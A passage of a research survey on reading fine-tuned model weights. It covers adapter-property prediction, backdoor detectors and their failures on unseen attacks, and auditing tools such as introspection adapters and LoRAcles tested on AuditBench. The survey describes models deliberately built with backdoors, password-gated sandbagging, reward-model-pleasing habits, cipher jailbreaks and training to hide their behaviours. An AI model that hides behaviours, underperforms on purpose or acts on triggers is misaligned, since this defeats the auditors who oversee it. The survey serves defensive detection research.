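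The researchers trained 2,350 Stable Diffusion adapters to test the method. In the main experiments, they fitted it on adapters for 15 sets of images and tested it on adapters for 35 other sets. The next table compares the method with a version that uses only the overall size of each layer's update.

| Root | Possible numbers of images | Average error, overall size only | Average error, singular values | Exactly right, singular values |
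|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 69.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 86.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 68.62 | 41.77 | 91.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 2.95 | 2.51 | 77.4% |

Overall size does nearly as well as the full set of singular values, except in the widest range. The method also needs few examples. In the range of 1 to 50 images, adapters for a single set of images were enough to reach about 80% accuracy.

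But in the last three rows, the method chooses among only five or six widely spaced numbers, so an average error of 1.48 images does not mean that it could distinguish 23 images from 27. The method also assumes, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, that all adapters have the same source model and training parameters. A higher learning rate or a longer training run can enlarge an update too, so on public adapters either could easily lead the method to underestimate the number of images.

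Stable Diffusion 2 was not trained from version 1.5, so the link between update size and number of images appears in at least two separate model trees. A predictor fitted to one tree may still not work on the other.

### New roots

None of these results shows that a metanetwork can predict the content of models descended from a root that wasn't represented in its training data. Horwitz et al. name this as a main limitation of ProbeX, which needs a new expert for every tree.

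To study differences between roots, researchers need several that are similar enough to compare. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pre-trained ten small vision transformers on ImageNet for *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*. Seven learned from labelled images and differed only in their random seeds, while the other three learned without labels. The group then fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100 in 24 ways, varying the optimiser, learning rate, seed and type of output layer. The best of the 240 fine-tuned models reached 85.1% accuracy.

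Among the models with at least 65% accuracy, the average distance between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its root was 325, compared with 2,753 between two roots. The distance from the root depended strongly on the optimiser, averaging 448 with AdamW but only 3.2 with plain stochastic gradient descent. A model fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent is almost a copy of its root, so a metanetwork given its full weights must find a tiny change in a vector that mostly describes the root.

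Trees this far apart are easy to distinguish, but the relationships within each tree are hard to recover. Falk and colleagues tested the method that recovers ancestry from weight distances and kurtosis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of real links found, was 0.82 when the models were successive snapshots of one training run. The score was less than 0.1 when the models also differed in seed, learning rate or output layer, and zero when they differed in optimiser.

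The group also tried to average models from different roots after aligning their neurons. No average across all ten roots was more than 1% accurate, the rate expected from guessing among 100 classes. The alignment may have failed, since such methods are less well established for transformers. If it worked, the roots differ in ways that neuron order cannot explain, even though they share an architecture and pre-training images.

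Falk's group did not train a metanetwork to predict properties. One could train a metanetwork on models from six of their seven supervised roots and test whether its predictions hold for models from the seventh. This would be a cleaner test than one using Model-J, whose roots differ in pre-training method or architecture. But all 240 models learned the same 100 classes, so the test could only cover predictions of accuracy or training settings, not of what a model has learned.

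## Studies that classify fine-tuned language models

Most metanetworks for fine-tuned language models read LoRA adapters, so they have to handle different pairs of factors B and A that have the same product BA and therefore represent the same weight update. ProbeX handles this for image generators by multiplying the factors, but in a large language model the product can be hundreds of times bigger than the factors. Two later metanetworks work on the factors without multiplying them out, and give the same output for every pair that represents the same update.

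### Building the symmetry into the layers

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, designed a metanetwork called GL-net. Its linear layers multiply each factor by a learned matrix on the outer side:

B → ΦB and A → AΨᵀ.

If somebody replaces B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, the results are ΦBG and G⁻¹AΨᵀ. The same G still connects them and cancels when they are multiplied. The group proves that every linear layer that is equivariant to this symmetry has this form. GL-net makes a prediction in three steps:

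1. Shrink the long side of each factor to about 32 with Φ and Ψ.
2. Multiply the shrunken factors, which gives a 32 × 32 matrix for each weight matrix that the adapter changes.
3. Put all these small matrices end to end and pass them to an ordinary neural network.

GL-net can also include a nonlinear step that rescales each row of B and each column of A by a number computed from BA. The group often left this step out because one linear layer was enough. With one layer, step 2 computes Φ(BA)Ψᵀ. ProbeX compresses a weight matrix from both sides in the same way, using its probes and its shared matrix V, but GL-net never has to form the full product BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 update, Φ and Ψ together have 262,144 coefficients, and the final network receives 1,024 numbers.

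GL-net accepts adapters of any rank because the small matrix is always 32 × 32. After training on rank-4 adapters for an image generator, it worked nearly as well on most other ranks up to 32, but less well on rank 1. A prediction took seconds at most, even for adapters sized for a 175-billion-weight language model.

### Performance and training data

To test GL-net on language models, Putterman's group trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The training data came from ARC, a collection of science questions from 20 sources. The group trained each adapter on the largest source and a random selection of the other 19, and also chose the learning rate and other settings at random. It then used metanetworks to predict which of the 19 sources an adapter was trained on, its loss on held-out questions, and its accuracy on ARC's harder test questions.

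| Input to the metanetwork | Sources, accuracy | Loss, R² | Test accuracy, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.516 | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Factors rotated to match a reference adapter | 0.550 | 0.821 | 0.965 |
| Singular values of BA | 0.551 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Full product BA | 0.625 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| Factors processed by GL-net | 0.605 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

The metanetwork that ignores the ambiguity does badly on every label. But singular values are enough to predict loss and accuracy, even though they leave out the directions in which an update acts. Reversing the sign of an update, for example, could easily ruin the model without changing the singular values. The learning rates in this collection span a factor of 100, so the size of the update probably provides most of the information needed to predict performance. Layer statistics were similarly successful on small networks trained with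 widely varying settings.

The scores for training sources are weak, and even 62.5% doesn't show that the weights identify any individual source. The number of dropped sources ranged from 1 to 19. A metanetwork that could tell only whether more than half were missing, and gave the same answer for all 19, would be right about 75% of the time. The task may also have been unusually hard, because all the sources contain similar questions and the largest one was in every training set.

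Putterman and colleagues had much more success with image generators. They trained each of 2,046 Stable Diffusion adapters on one photograph per class from up to ten dissimilar classes. GL-net predicted which classes were present with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 49.6% using raw factors and 65.6% using singular values. Every adapter had the same placeholder prompt, so the class names could not have leaked in through the text, as they might have in other collections. One weakness is that the collection has two adapters for each combination of classes. Unless the group kept these pairs together when splitting the data, most test adapters had the same combination of classes as an adapter in the training set.

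Singular values predicted the number of classes an adapter had learned with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for GL-net. GL-net seems to have recognised the classes one by one and counted them, since counting this way with its error rate would give the right total 46.1% of the time. The amount of training data affects the size of an update, while the content of the data is mostly reflected in the update's directions.

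### Removing the ambiguity before the metanetwork

*W2T* (Weight-to-Token; Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) deals with the symmetry before any learning takes place. It converts all equivalent pairs of factors to the same standard form, so an ordinary transformer can process them. It uses a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small triangular matrix R. It also uses a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components, each with an output direction u, an input direction v and a strength σ, called the singular value.

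1. Decompose the factors as B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the small parts to get the core M = R_B R_Aᵀ. For a rank-8 adapter this is only 8 × 8.
3. Apply the SVD to the core, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. Convert the directions back to full length with U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. The update is now a sum of components, BA = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.
5. Turn each component into one token. Separate learned projections compress u and v, and σ controls how the result is scaled and shifted.
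6. Let a first transformer combine the tokens of each weight matrix, giving more weight to components with larger σ.
7. Add labels for the layer and the type of matrix, and let a second transformer combine all the matrices into one description of the adapter.

For example, take the rank-1 factors B = (2, 4) and A = (1, 3). Their lengths are 4.47 and 3.16, so σ is the product, 14.14, and the directions are u = (0.45, 0.89) and v = (0.32, 0.95). The equivalent factors (4, 8) and (0.5, 1.5) have lengths 8.94 and 1.58, which give the same product and the same directions. The only ambiguity left in this example is that u and v can both change sign, so W2T fixes the sign by a rule. Components with exactly equal singular values could also mix, but trained adapters rarely have such components.

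Computing the SVD through the small core gives the same result as applying it to the full update. In the group's test, it took 0.78 milliseconds instead of 73.

### What W2T can predict

The group trained its language adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. It made 20,000 adapters each trained on a single text labelled with up to 28 emotions, and 10,000 trained on the easier ARC questions with varying training settings. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it made 10,177 adapters that each learned one person's face and 11,788 that each learned one photograph of a bird. The group used 80% of the adapters in each collection for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

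The next table gives AUROC for each attribute, which here measures how well the scores separate adapters with the attribute from those without it. Suppose two adapters trained on angry texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two others score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an angry adapter with one of the others, and the angry adapter scores higher in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings by accuracy.

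| Metanetwork | Emotions | Facial attributes | Bird attributes | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, raw factors | 0.494 | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.716 |
| Convolutional network, raw factors | 0.518 | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.754 |
| GL-net | 0.478 | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.942 |
| W2T | 0.613 | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.954 |

On facial attributes, the two methods that handle the ambiguity score far higher than those that don't, and almost the same as each other. When Han, Neri and colleagues gave the raw factors to W2T's own transformers, the scores fell close to those of the other raw-factor methods. Removing either transformer lowered the scores much less, so most of the improvement comes from removing the ambiguity. The collection has only one adapter per person, so these metanetworks could not score well by recognising people from the training set.

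Emotions were the hardest label to predict, and only W2T did clearly better than guessing. Each adapter had little chance to learn because it was trained on a single text, between one and four times. The low score is therefore weak evidence about adapters trained on thousands of documents.

The ARC adapters had the opposite limitation. They were all trained on the same questions, so their accuracy varied only with the training settings and chance. W2T's predictions were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points. The group did not compare it with a metanetwork that uses only singular values, although that had been enough on the similar task with Qwen2.

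A harder test used the metanetwork trained to predict ARC accuracy to search a mixed collection of 1,296 adapters for four tasks. It ranked the collection by similarity to a query adapter trained on a few examples. The ranking was scored by how many of the top results were trained on the same task as the query, with 1 being perfect. W2T averaged 0.66, GL-net 0.44 and a direct comparison of raw weights 0.36. A random order would score about 0.25, because each task accounts for about a quarter of the collection. W2T scored 0.99 for the harder ARC questions, which resemble its training task, but for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 0.25, no better than a random order.

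W2T was also trained only on facial adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on those for version 1.5, where it reached an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.893 for a metanetwork trained on version 1.5. But the two versions belong to the same model tree, so this result does not show that W2T would work on adapters from an unfamiliar tree.

*Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, a 2025 workshop study, also compares language models while treating equivalent weights as the same. It finds that fine-tuned weights contain information about the fine-tuning data, and that the final weights can sometimes be predicted from a partly fine-tuned model. This supports the general idea behind GL-net and W2T, but the work is at an early stage and does not show how detailed the recoverable information is.

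### Backdoors and the early linear detectors

Backdoor detection is a useful test of whether a metanetwork works on unfamiliar models, because attackers can create backdoors unlike those in its training set.

Much of the early work used models from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran a series of detection contests. ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a flat boundary can separate the weights of clean and poisoned models. Their method had four main steps:

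1. Subtract the weights of the common ancestor, if there is one.
2. Divide each weight tensor by its standard deviation.
3. Choose the 25 most informative tensors, and from these the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the two groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability.

Subtracting the weights of a shared ancestor makes no difference on its own to a linear classifier. It helped when combined with the rescaling in step 2, presumably because the rescaling then applied to the change from fine-tuning and not to the much larger inherited weights.

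The group reported good detection on many of the contest datasets, which included question-answering and sentiment models. On models trained from random weights, the basic detector could be little better than guessing. Sorting the values in each tensor improved it dramatically on these models but made the results slightly worse on fine-tuned ones. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which the positions of weights were most useful when networks started from the same weights.

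*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's own account, also describes this linear approach. But the training and test models in these contests came from the same round, so a high score does not show that a detector would detect a new kind of attack.

### Perfect scores on familiar attacks

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses only 20 numbers per adapter. These are five statistics of the update to each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread), and the kurtosis of the entries. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule connecting a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the update in a few directions.

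For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the group fitted a logistic regression to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three regressions classified every new adapter correctly.

This result is impressive, but the test was narrow. The poisoned test adapters contained the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the clean ones had learned tasks that were also in the training set. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The detectors were also specific to their base models. Across the three models, the base model affected the adapters' statistics more than the backdoor did. A new base model therefore needs its own labelled adapters, just as a new model tree needs its own ProbeX expert.

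### Unseen attacks and adapter types

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors work on attacks missing from their training data, using PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters. The paper's detector, also called Z-PEFT, computes 16 spectral statistics, such as singular values and their entropy, for each attention head. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 32 heads, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to 512. A logistic regression then predicts whether the adapter has a backdoor.

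The next table gives Z-PEFT's AUROC on adapters for Llama-2-7B.

| Training adapters | Test adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks and adapter types | The same kinds | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks | One of the other three, average of 12 pairs | 0.872 |
| Three of the four attacks | The fourth, average of four tests | 0.943 |
| Everything except one attack on instruction data | That attack | 0.635 |
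| All adapter types except AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

Scores near 1 on familiar attacks did not reliably predict scores on new ones, and the size of the drop varied widely. Z-PEFT still scored at least 0.96 on every adapter rank it had not seen, and at least 0.99 on four adapter types. But on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that allocates rank between matrices during training, it ranked most clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. It had separated AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when its training set included some, so the weights did contain the signal, and the error came from the rule the detector had learned without them.

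Training on several attacks gives an average of 0.943, which is no higher than the result from choosing the best single training attack for each test. But making that choice requires knowing which attack to expect, so training on several attacks is more practical for a defender.

PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that uses the full updates, scored at least 0.996 on familiar attacks and an average of 0.815 on unfamiliar ones. It averaged 0.840 when trained on three attacks, although the researchers stopped its training after 24 hours; Z-PEFT needed about half an hour.

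The group also tested a five-statistic version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which averaged an AUROC of 0.479 on unseen attacks. It also did poorly when its training and test adapters contained the same attack, with an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four attacks. A small set of statistics that works perfectly on one research collection can therefore be almost useless on another. Part of the reason may be that PADBench contains only query and value matrices, while the 20-number version of the detector uses all four kinds.

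Pitzalis and colleagues trained a separate detector for each base model, so their results do not cover base models that the detector had not seen in training. To calculate accuracy, they also set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a real user would not know. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the detector ranks the adapters.

### Learning only from harmless faults

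*Watch the Weights*, a 2025 workshop paper, instead uses an unsupervised method that interprets the weights of fine-tuned language models directly, without training on examples of attacks. It argues that backdoors are by definition unlike the data a defender has, so a method should not depend on having data that resembles them.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a detector on harmless faults. The detector is a language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, and it examines one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each. A learned projection turns each row of a weight matrix into a token, with a marker for the matrix it came from. The language model receives these tokens and a question, such as whether the network has dead neurons, and gives a short answer from a fixed list.

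The researchers generated about 4,400 small networks for training. Some were normal, others had faults such as dead neurons, added noise or an attention matrix scaled up too far, and none had a backdoor. For the test, the language model answered 13 questions about each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, and the researchers combined its answers into one suspicion score. The score's AUROC was 0.93 for one standard type of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four types.

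| Type of backdoor in the mixture | Overall size of the weights | Best hand-made statistic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Adjusted to look normal | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Weaker | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| In a different part of the network | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The hand-made statistic measures the part of the network that the standard backdoor changes most. It is slightly better than the language model on that type of backdoor but no better than guessing on the last two types. Although the language model's ranking is never the most accurate possible, it does not fail completely on any type, which matters more when the attacker's method is unknown.

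A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 still makes many errors. The score threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors also flagged 20% of clean networks. In a repository of 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, the same rates would flag about nine of the ten and about 198 clean models. The detector could narrow down which models to examine with a slower test, but its score alone would not be enough to reject a model.

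The backdoors may also have been less new than they seem, because one of the harmless faults was a shortcut that made a particular input token favour a particular class, much as a simple backdoor does. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge this similarity. They did not train a smaller metanetwork on the same faults, so it is unclear whether a language model was necessary. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 using the language model's early layers, where the processing still resembles simple weight statistics.

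The researchers had first trained the language model to simulate the small networks. It could not do several steps of the calculation at once, but it reached 99% accuracy when ordinary code combined its answers for individual matrices. Starting the backdoor detector from this simulator lowered its AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. The change improved detection of the standard type but made the last two types much harder to detect, so learning to calculate a network's output did not generally help the model detect abnormal weights.

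All of these small networks were trained from scratch, so the experiment does not test fine-tuned models or shared roots. The method also gives the language model every row of every matrix, which the researchers expect to become impractical beyond a few million weights. The weights of a full language model would have to be compressed first, and compression might remove the signs of a backdoor.

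## Studies that describe fine-tuned language models in words

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to answer open questions about a fine-tuned model, such as what it learned and whether it has any unusual behaviors. Methods with fixed outputs can find only what their designers thought to look for. For example, a backdoor detector gives a single score, and the language model that Kabra and colleagues trained to read raw weights picks its answers from a fixed list.

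The three main methods are Diff Interpretation Tuning, introspection adapters and LoRAcles. The first two run the fine-tuned model with an extra adapter attached, so that the model describes itself. Only LoRAcles take weights as input, as a metanetwork does. All three learn from the same kind of dataset, which contains many models fine-tuned from one root, each labelled with a description of what it learned.

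### Diff Interpretation Tuning

The earliest of the three comes from Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. Choose a label, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model write training conversations that fit it.
2. Fine-tune the base model M on these conversations, which gives a model Mᵢ with a known label yᵢ. Repeat this for thousands of labels.
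3. Attach one extra LoRA adapter D to each Mᵢ in turn. Train only D, so that every combined model answers a fixed question q, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", with its own label.
4. Attach D to a new model fine-tuned from M and ask the same question.

Training minimises the average loss

L(D) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ + D),

where Mᵢ + D is the fine-tuned model with the extra adapter. The question and the adapter are the same for every model, so the answers can differ only because the models do. In a layer with base weights W and a fine-tuning update Δᵢ, an input x produces

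(W + Δᵢ + D)x = Wx + Δᵢx + Dx.

D receives Δᵢ only through its effect on the signals passing through the network, not as a list of numbers. For a LoRA update, this effect depends only on the product BA, so D avoids the ambiguity in the factors B and A that GL-net and W2T had to handle. Goel's group do not determine whether D mainly interprets the weights or the signals.

For the first test, the group made 4,760 models with hidden topics. One model kept referring to American basketball, but only if the user's message began with a code that started with three particular digits. The group trained D on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100, which had new topics. For the second test, they trained each of 8,860 models on 100 invented news stories about one event and kept 100 models for testing. The correct answer was a headline that did not appear in the stories. A language model graded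 all answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct one.

| Adapter trained on | Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | Qwen3-4B, news | Gemma 3 4B, hidden topics | Gemma 3 4B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter works very well on the kind of model it was trained on and is almost useless on the other kind. The answers' format doesn't explain the failure, because another language model first converted them from topics to headlines or the reverse. Goel's group blame the training data's small size and lack of variety. Lack of variety seems the more likely cause, since the 4,660 topics are all examples of one kind of behaviour.

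Other changes hurt performance much less. The hidden-topic adapter still scored 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. It was trained only on rank-1 updates, but it also worked on higher-rank updates and on fully fine-tuned models, though less well on fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

The method could not recover the triggers. When the group trained D to output the three digits instead of the topic, D was wrong for all 100 test models with each of five base models. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries. The group suggest, in what they call partly speculation, that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by producing some of it, whereas finding the trigger means working backwards through whatever the model uses to recognise it. Twenty ordinary questions with the trigger in front of each revealed the topic about as well as D did, so the method's benefit is that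 it can be used when the trigger is unknown.

### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic method but addressed the lack of variety by building models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
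| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple decision rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

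For most categories, the group told a language model to behave in a certain way, kept the responses that showed the behaviour, and fine-tuned the base model on them without the instruction. They also added controls against superficial cues. They then trained the introspection adapter in two stages:

1. Train one adapter across 90% of the models, as in Diff Interpretation Tuning, but with about 100 differently worded questions for each model.
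2. Generate answers for the remaining 10%, have a language model grade them from 1 to 10, and train the adapter to prefer better answers to worse ones. The preferred answer must score at least 7 and the other at least 2 points less.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This stage also pairs the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours, to discourage plausible but false reports. DPO improved the results on familiar kinds of behaviour and on very different models.

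The group consider the larger base model the most important change. In the Qwen3 family, the share of answers that correctly described a held-out behaviour rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an introspection adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

The adapter can be very small. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers. Shenoy et al. conclude that the fine-tuned model already contains the information in a form it can easily put into words, and the adapter mostly brings it out.

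### Finding hidden behaviours in AuditBench

AuditBench is a public collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. It covers 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, each implanted in four models. The four models differ in how they were taught the behaviour (from example conversations or invented documents) and in which of two methods was used to train them not to confess to it. All 56 are LoRA fine-tunes, as *svd on weight differences for model auditing* points out, so the collection can't be used to test methods on fully fine-tuned models.

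In the standard test, a language model acting as an investigator chats with one of these models and can use one or more auditing tools. The investigator then makes ten ranked guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

The lead of six points equals three or four of the 56 models. The 59% also includes what the investigator could find out just by chatting. Shenoy's group used an adapter trained on six of the eight categories because it gave the best overall results, so some of the lead may come from choosing the best version after seeing the scores. When they asked the models directly, without an investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56.

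The group also tried the method on three other kinds of model:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally otherwise. A language model condensed the adapter's many answers into five guesses, one of which was right in 57.8% of runs. The answers mentioned that the model no longer refused harmful requests but never the cipher.
- One model had 52 habits meant to please a reward model, the program that scores responses during training. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with two without it, but not the goal behind them.
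- Two models from the UK AI Security Institute underperformed on purpose, and ten earlier methods had failed to detect this reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers mentioned some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models without this behaviour.

On the sandbagging models, the answers usually got the details wrong, naming passwords and types of question like those in the adapter's training data. Shenoy's group acknowledge that, with only two such models, the higher rate could also come from some other feature they share with the sandbagging models used in training.

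### Which training behaviours matter

The group trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five and seven categories to measure the effect of variety. The share of correct answers on held-out behaviours rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

The two results may measure different things. If the held-out behaviours always came from all seven categories, which seems likely, part of the rise to 64.4% comes from having more of the test categories in the training data. AuditBench is outside every category, so it is the better test of whether an adapter works on new kinds of behaviour. Adding variety soon stopped improving results on AuditBench.

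Adding more models to each category seems to matter even less. In another experiment, the group trained adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on all eight categories but used fewer models from each. An adapter trained on 40% of the models did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them, and nearly as well on held-out behaviours.

Some categories can make the results worse. When the group trained adapters on seven of the eight categories, accuracy on AuditBench averaged 40.5% without benign role-play and 25.6% with it. The group suggests that training on many harmless models of the same type makes the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. However, only one of the eight combinations leaves out benign role-play, and the group notes that results vary considerably between training runs.

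Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the adapter can also memorise its training models. They trained on 520 of the Qwen3-14B models that Shenoy's group had released. After about 300 steps, the adapter had seen each model around 18 times and had largely memorised them, and its AuditBench score had peaked. Their remedy is to create additional models by blending pairs of existing ones,

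θ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A language model merges the two descriptions into a new label. With blended models making up 75% of the training examples, the highest share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 points, a relative gain of 31%. This corresponds to a rise from about 15% to about 20%.

Blending two models preserves some of each one's behaviour because both were fine-tuned from the same base model. It requires no further fine-tuning, but it only recombines behaviours already in the collection. Blending gained only 0.36 points on the hardest AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained more strongly not to confess it.

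### LoRAcles: weight updates as input

A workshop paper from 2026, *LoRAcles*, describes a method that never runs the fine-tuned model. Instead, a second language model receives the weight update and answers questions about it. The training adapters come from small sets of documents, so researchers don't have to invent a behaviour for each one. The model card *LoRAcle* gives the details for one base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has 48 layers and passes vectors of 2,048 numbers between them:

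1. Train about 13,400 adapters of rank 16, each for 16 steps on a different set of documents, and pair each with a question and answer about those documents.
2. Find the 16 strongest directions in the update to each kind of weight matrix. Use input directions for matrices that read from the vectors passed between layers, and output directions for matrices that write to them.
3. Turn each direction into a token. With seven kinds of matrix in each layer, this gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 tokens.
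4. Put 5,376 placeholders in the prompt of the unmodified base model. Near the start of the network, replace the vector h at each placeholder with h + ‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the token's direction with length 1.
5. Train a new adapter of rank 256 on the base model so that it answers the question correctly.

All the directions have the same format as the base model's own internal vectors. This probably makes them easier to interpret than raw weights, since some directions already have meanings in the base model. It also limits each LoRAcle to one base model because, according to the card, a LoRAcle could not interpret tokens from another.

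The tokens leave out much of the update. Unlike W2T, a LoRAcle receives only one direction from each component, and the component's strength affects only the order of the tokens, because every direction is rescaled in step 4. The published code computes the directions from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ, where ΔW is the update. Both products are the same for −ΔW, so an update and its exact opposite give the same tokens. Adapters for opposite habits are unlikely to be exact opposites, but a LoRAcle may still be poor at distinguishing updates that strengthen a habit from updates that weaken it.

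### Matched, random and shuffled tokens

A language model can often write a plausible description without using the weights, because descriptions resemble one another. A test for this measured how well the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle predicted the correct answers for 181 held-out adapters when given different tokens. The measure was the loss, which is the average of −log p over the words and word fragments of the answer, where p is the probability the LoRAcle gave to each. A lower loss means better predictions.

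| Tokens given to the LoRAcle | Loss |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter (matched) | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| From another adapter (shuffled) | 2.68 |

If the LoRAcle ignored the tokens, all three losses would be the same. Compared with tokens made of random numbers, the right tokens make each part of the correct answer about twice as probable on average, since e^(2.49 − 1.80) ≈ 2. Tokens from another adapter are worse than random ones because they lead the LoRAcle to describe the wrong documents. The comparison with random tokens therefore gives a more conservative estimate of how much the right tokens help.

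The test shows that the answers depend on the weights, but not that they are accurate, because recognising the general subject of the documents would lower the loss considerably. The card warns that this LoRAcle can attach the wrong name to a correctly described event, and recommends using it to identify topics and behaviour, not exact facts.

The test can also reveal a LoRAcle that isn't reading its input. On another base model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the matched and shuffled losses were at first almost identical. Doubling the strength of the inserted directions fixed this, as ceselder, in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, reports. The losses for 150 held-out adapters were then 1.926 with matched tokens and 2.470 with shuffled ones. (ceselder is the name of the Hugging Face account that publishes these LoRAcles.)

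A similar failure occurred in a LoRAcle for adapters of different ranks. According to ceselder's model card, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, the first version did not use its tokens and identified none of the AuditBench behaviours. Changing how the training adapters were scaled for rank solved the problem. The card attributes the failure to token sizes that varied too much between ranks. This is puzzling, because the card also describes the tokens as normalised before they enter the model.

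### LoRAcle scores on AuditBench

The workshop paper describes LoRAcles as state of the art on AuditBench, but the published scores use two very different measures: the share of models with at least one correct answer, and the share of all answers that are correct.

| System | Base model | Models with at least one right answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter, six categories | Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | – |
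| Introspection adapter, five categories | Qwen3-14B | – | 10.0% |
| Introspection adapter, blended models | Qwen3-14B | – | About 20% |
| LoRAcle for different ranks | Qwen3-14B | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| LoRAcle after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 56.0% |

A method can have a low share of right answers and still get at least one right for most models. The LoRAcles gave six answers for each model. If each answer had an independent 13.1% chance of being right, at least one would be right for 57% of models. Even scores in the same column are only roughly comparable, because the studies also differ in the number of answers, the questions and the grading. The investigator's 59% differs further because it comes from ten guesses made after a whole investigation.

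ceselder found that grading against looser descriptions of the AuditBench behaviours raised scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, so anyone who knew the list could name ten of them for every model and succeed 71% of the time. A method that researchers have repeatedly tuned on AuditBench therefore needs testing on other behaviours too.

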